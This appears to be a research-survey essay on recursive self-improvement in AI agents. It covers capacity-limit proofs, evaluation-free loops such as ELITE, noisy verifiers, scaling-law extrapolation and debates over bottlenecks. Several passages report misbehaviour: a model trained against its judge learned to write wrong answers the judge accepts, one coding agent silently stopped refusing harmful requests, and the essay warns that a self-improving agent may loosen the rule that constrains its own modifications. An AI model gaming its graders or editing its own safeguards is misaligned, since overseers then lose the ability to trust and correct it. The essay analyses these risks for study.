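*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a mathematical model of self-improvement in which a learner picks a rule for classifying examples and can also change the family of rules it picks from. The paper measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can match any labelling of 20 examples, it can fit random labels on those examples perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a real pattern.

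In one example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that would make its results look better. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 points. Each increase seems justified, but without a cap the learner eventually reaches a degree high enough to fit whatever data it has.

Wang and colleagues proved that learning is guaranteed for every possible source of data if and only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of all the rules the learner could reach by modifying itself. They then propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

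- The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new family lies within a larger family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here τ is the smallest real improvement the developer wants, and ε is a margin for chance. With n validation examples and a probability δ that the margin fails, ε is roughly

√( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The measured error may be up to ε too high for the old rule and up to ε too low for the new one, so a measured fall of 2ε + τ guarantees a real fall of at least τ. The developer can reuse the validation data for any number of changes, as long as nobody used it to set K or the thresholds. However, the test is very strict. With K = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a change must lower the measured error by more than 20 points. With a million examples, the required fall would be about 2 points.

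This result does not prove that self-improvement needs reliable measurement. Without the limit on capacity, no guarantee covers every source of data, but a learner may still do well on the data it encounters. For example, large neural networks can often fit random labels and yet work well on new examples. The proofs also assume that the source of data never changes and that the learner modifies one aspect of itself at a time. An agent that rewrites several parts of itself at once and then takes on new kinds of work breaks both assumptions.

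### Improving without a score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents a direct counterexample to the claim that self-improvement is impossible without reliable measurement. It describes ELITE, a loop that improves a coding agent without running any candidate on benchmark tasks. One of the researchers is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, in which every change requires a proof.

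In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness. It builds each improvement on its own copy of the agent. Automatic checks discard copies that do not compile or lack a required interface. The model then reads the remaining copies, looks for mechanisms that would work well together and rewrites them as one new agent. This agent replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks that it runs properly.

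Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The table gives averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, except for the starting agent. Resource figures for the two older systems come from their original runs.

| | Task attempts in the loop | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
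| Starting agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The comparison on SWE-bench Pro is less fair to ELITE than it looks. The other two systems used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches, so their results there are development scores, whereas ELITE had never used those tasks. Nearly all of those two systems' gains disappeared on the other two benchmarks. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to pick the best of the seven versions by its score on 30 of the Pro tasks, it reached 91.7% on Pro but did worse than the original ELITE on the other benchmarks. That was a single run, but it fits the same pattern of high scores on the tasks used for selection that don't carry over to other benchmarks.

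ELITE still needed automatic checks. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and only 45.3% on Polyglot. The model that combined the improvements also used its own judgement about what good software looks like. ELITE shows that a self-improvement loop can work without measuring performance, at least for a while, if it checks whether programs work and includes a model that knows enough about code to judge it.

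Much of the improvement may have been easy to find. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added only a net 5 points, and two of them lowered the score. A stronger test started from mini-swe-agent, an established harness, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Six updates raised its Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its scores also rose by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This was also a single run, and a better coding agent is not necessarily better at making improvements.

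### How many mistakes can a loop afford?

Most loops do measure performance, but imperfectly. Suppose that 80% of promotions are real improvements worth 0.5 points each, and the other 20% lose 0.1 points each. The average promotion then gains

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38 points

Progress stops only if a false promotion costs 2 points, which is four times what a real one gains. If p is the share of promotions that are real improvements, the break-even point is

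loss per false promotion / gain per real promotion = p / (1 − p)

This helps explain how best-of-K selection could end as high as REUSE in the Covertype experiment, although 19% of its promotions were false.

Training on unreliable pass/fail verdicts has a similar threshold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which every answer is either good or bad. The direction of learning depends on

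J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted

Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, falls towards zero if J is negative, and drifts if J is exactly zero. A verifier that accepts 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones would therefore still help, though slowly.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this by adding random errors to the verdicts during training. The best average unit-test score in a run was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of both good and bad answers, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30%. At 50%, which makes the verdicts random, the best score was 0.781. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the model clearly tolerated a lot of random error.

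Both the calculation and the experiment assume that the error rate stays the same as the system changes, but with a biased grader it changes too. In Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems, training taught the model to write the kind of wrong answers that its judge accepted. In a self-improvement loop, the same effect would lower p during the run.

A few large hidden losses can also outweigh many gains. In the example above, if one promotion in 50 lowered some untested ability by 20 points, these losses would average 0.4 points per promotion, more than the 0.38 gained.

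Late in a run, gains that are too small to detect become a problem. Suppose the remaining improvements are worth 0.05 points each and the test is so noisy that only 20% of promoted changes are real improvements. The system then gets worse overall if the average false promotion lowers its performance by more than 0.0125 points.

### The price of measuring

Measurement can slow a loop down because it often uses most of the budget. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) puts the cost of one self-edit at about $0.12 and the cost of testing the result on 50 Polyglot tasks at $6.00, so testing would account for 98% of the total. The paper's method, SIFT, instead uses a language model to compare candidates in pairs. Each comparison costs about $0.04 and a candidate needs at most ten, so judging it costs less than $0.50.

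Judgements that take few resources to make can be inaccurate. In a single run, Ren and colleagues used SIFT-style comparisons to choose among ELITE's candidates. The final agent scored 85.0% on Pro but 46.0% on Polyglot, far below the starting agent's 64.0%.

Another way to save money is to use a cheaper model for the work that the loop evaluates. Iacob and colleagues report that almost all of their system's cost came from evaluation. In a paper-reviewing experiment, they kept GPT-5.5 for proposing edits but ran the reviewers on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Performance stayed close to that of GPT-5.5 throughout, and the search cost fell by a factor of 13.

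A loop may also need fewer tests than its designers assume. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) varied how much testing guided the search for a better harness. After ten fully tested candidates, raising the search budget from 20% to 40% did not consistently improve the final result. When the budget is limited, it may be best to test sparsely during the search and then audit the finalists carefully.

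### Predicting large models from small ones

Delay is a bigger problem in pre-training, where the value of a change may appear only in a large model that is slow and expensive to train. So developers try ideas on small models and extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments now cost more than the final training run.

The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls with size and data:

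loss = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. The constants ζ, η, ι and κ describe how quickly the loss falls, while ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. This ε is unrelated to the one in the two gates. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one.

A design that performs worse than another in small models can perform better in large ones. Suppose the losses of designs A and B are 1.7 + 1.5/s^0.3 and 1.6 + 1.7/s^0.3, where s is the model's size relative to the test model. At s = 1, A is better, with a loss of 3.2 against 3.3. B overtakes A at about s = 10, and at s = 1,000 B's loss is 1.81 against 1.89 for A. A self-improvement loop that tested only small models would reject B.

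Lourie and colleagues found that careless tuning is a major cause of bad predictions. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no reliable law appeared. A law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are particularly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

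Thorough tuning is practical at small scale, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But extrapolation remains risky even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Placing them before each block of computation worked better at every size they examined. When they extrapolated to larger sizes with a separate ε for each design, the other design eventually overtook it. With a shared ε, it never did, and there was not enough data to determine which assumption was right.

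Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. A poor fit can still lead to the right choice between two designs, so 61% is not the rate of wrong choices. Lourie, Cho and colleagues suggest comparing designs by loss instead, but this works only if both designs use the same training data, and many improvers change the data.

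Some improvements found in small experiments do carry over to large models. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a training algorithm that came out of work on a small language model in 2024. It cut that model's training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers later used it for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

### What people still supply

When formal tests are missing or misleading, researchers decide what to try and which results to believe. Chen, Wang and Qu describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. In most of the work they surveyed, people still audit the results. They also distinguish checking a result from deciding what is worth evaluating, and a better checker does not solve the second problem.

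AI agents seem weak at deciding which research ideas to pursue and when to abandon them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed. The experiment dates from the summer of 2026, and newer models may do better. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this weakness an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether recursive self-improvement depends on overcoming it.

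Users and markets provide another check. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI system improving itself in an isolated data centre would get better at its benchmarks and only appear to approach superintelligence. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench submissions that automatic graders accept. He adds that for many kinds of work, the necessary data do not exist until customers react to a real product, so no simulation can supply them.

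Reed's argument is persuasive for running a company or negotiating a treaty. It is weaker for AI research, much of which happens on computers and has measurable results, such as a faster program or a lower loss. An isolated loop might therefore become much better at building AI while remaining poor at other work. Users are also imperfect judges, since they can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. The market can take months to respond.

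### Is self-improvement "lossy"?

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are helping to improve models, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at optimising one number, such as the loss on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

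Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because copies of similar models produce similar ideas and people have to supervise them. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n agents, then

speed-up = 1 / [ (1 − f) + f/n ]

If nine tenths of the work can be divided among agents (f = 0.9), a hundred agents make it 9.2 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. Lambert thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments. Company politics also slows the work, since people decide which projects get scarce computing power.

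One reader of the essay suggested that these frictions might fade as models get better at dividing up research. Another asked whether researchers could turn much of their work into tasks that are easy to verify, which agents already do well. Either change would raise f. If f rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 100 times.

A third reader objected to the word "lossy" because they expected an argument that self-improvement raises one ability at the expense of others. Such losses occur in experiments, but Lambert's argument is mainly about bottlenecks.

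Others expect much more from automation. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he reluctantly believes AI will eventually do AI research from end to end. Two METR researchers who had studied the economics of the question considered several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming (METR, 2026). They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

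The note also points out that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. His lossy process could still qualify under the broader definition, which only requires that improvements make a system better at producing further improvements. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed fits poorly with a linear trend, but it covers too short a period to refute one.

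### Improvement that nobody has checked

The case for measurement is strongest on safety. ELITE's loop could not detect that two of its updates had made the agent worse. Those updates lowered the agent's score on a coding benchmark by a few points, but the loop would also have failed to detect that an agent had stopped refusing harmful requests, as the coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues often did. The break-even calculation is not reassuring here, because many small gains in coding do not make up for one serious accident.

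Showing that a system is safe also takes more evidence than showing that it has improved. To be 95% confident that a dangerous failure occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. Checking each of 50 promotions this way would take 150,000 trials, and the results would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

The two-gate rule has another weakness if the agent can edit it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing a higher score may have an incentive to loosen the limit that makes its learning trustworthy. They propose making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to it to preserve the limit. That last requirement would also need protection from edits, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

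A developer with poor measurements can reduce the danger in other ways, for example by restricting an agent's access to tools or requiring a person to approve each promotion. Better measurement can also increase the danger by speeding up self-improvement, particularly if the tests cover capability more thoroughly than safety.
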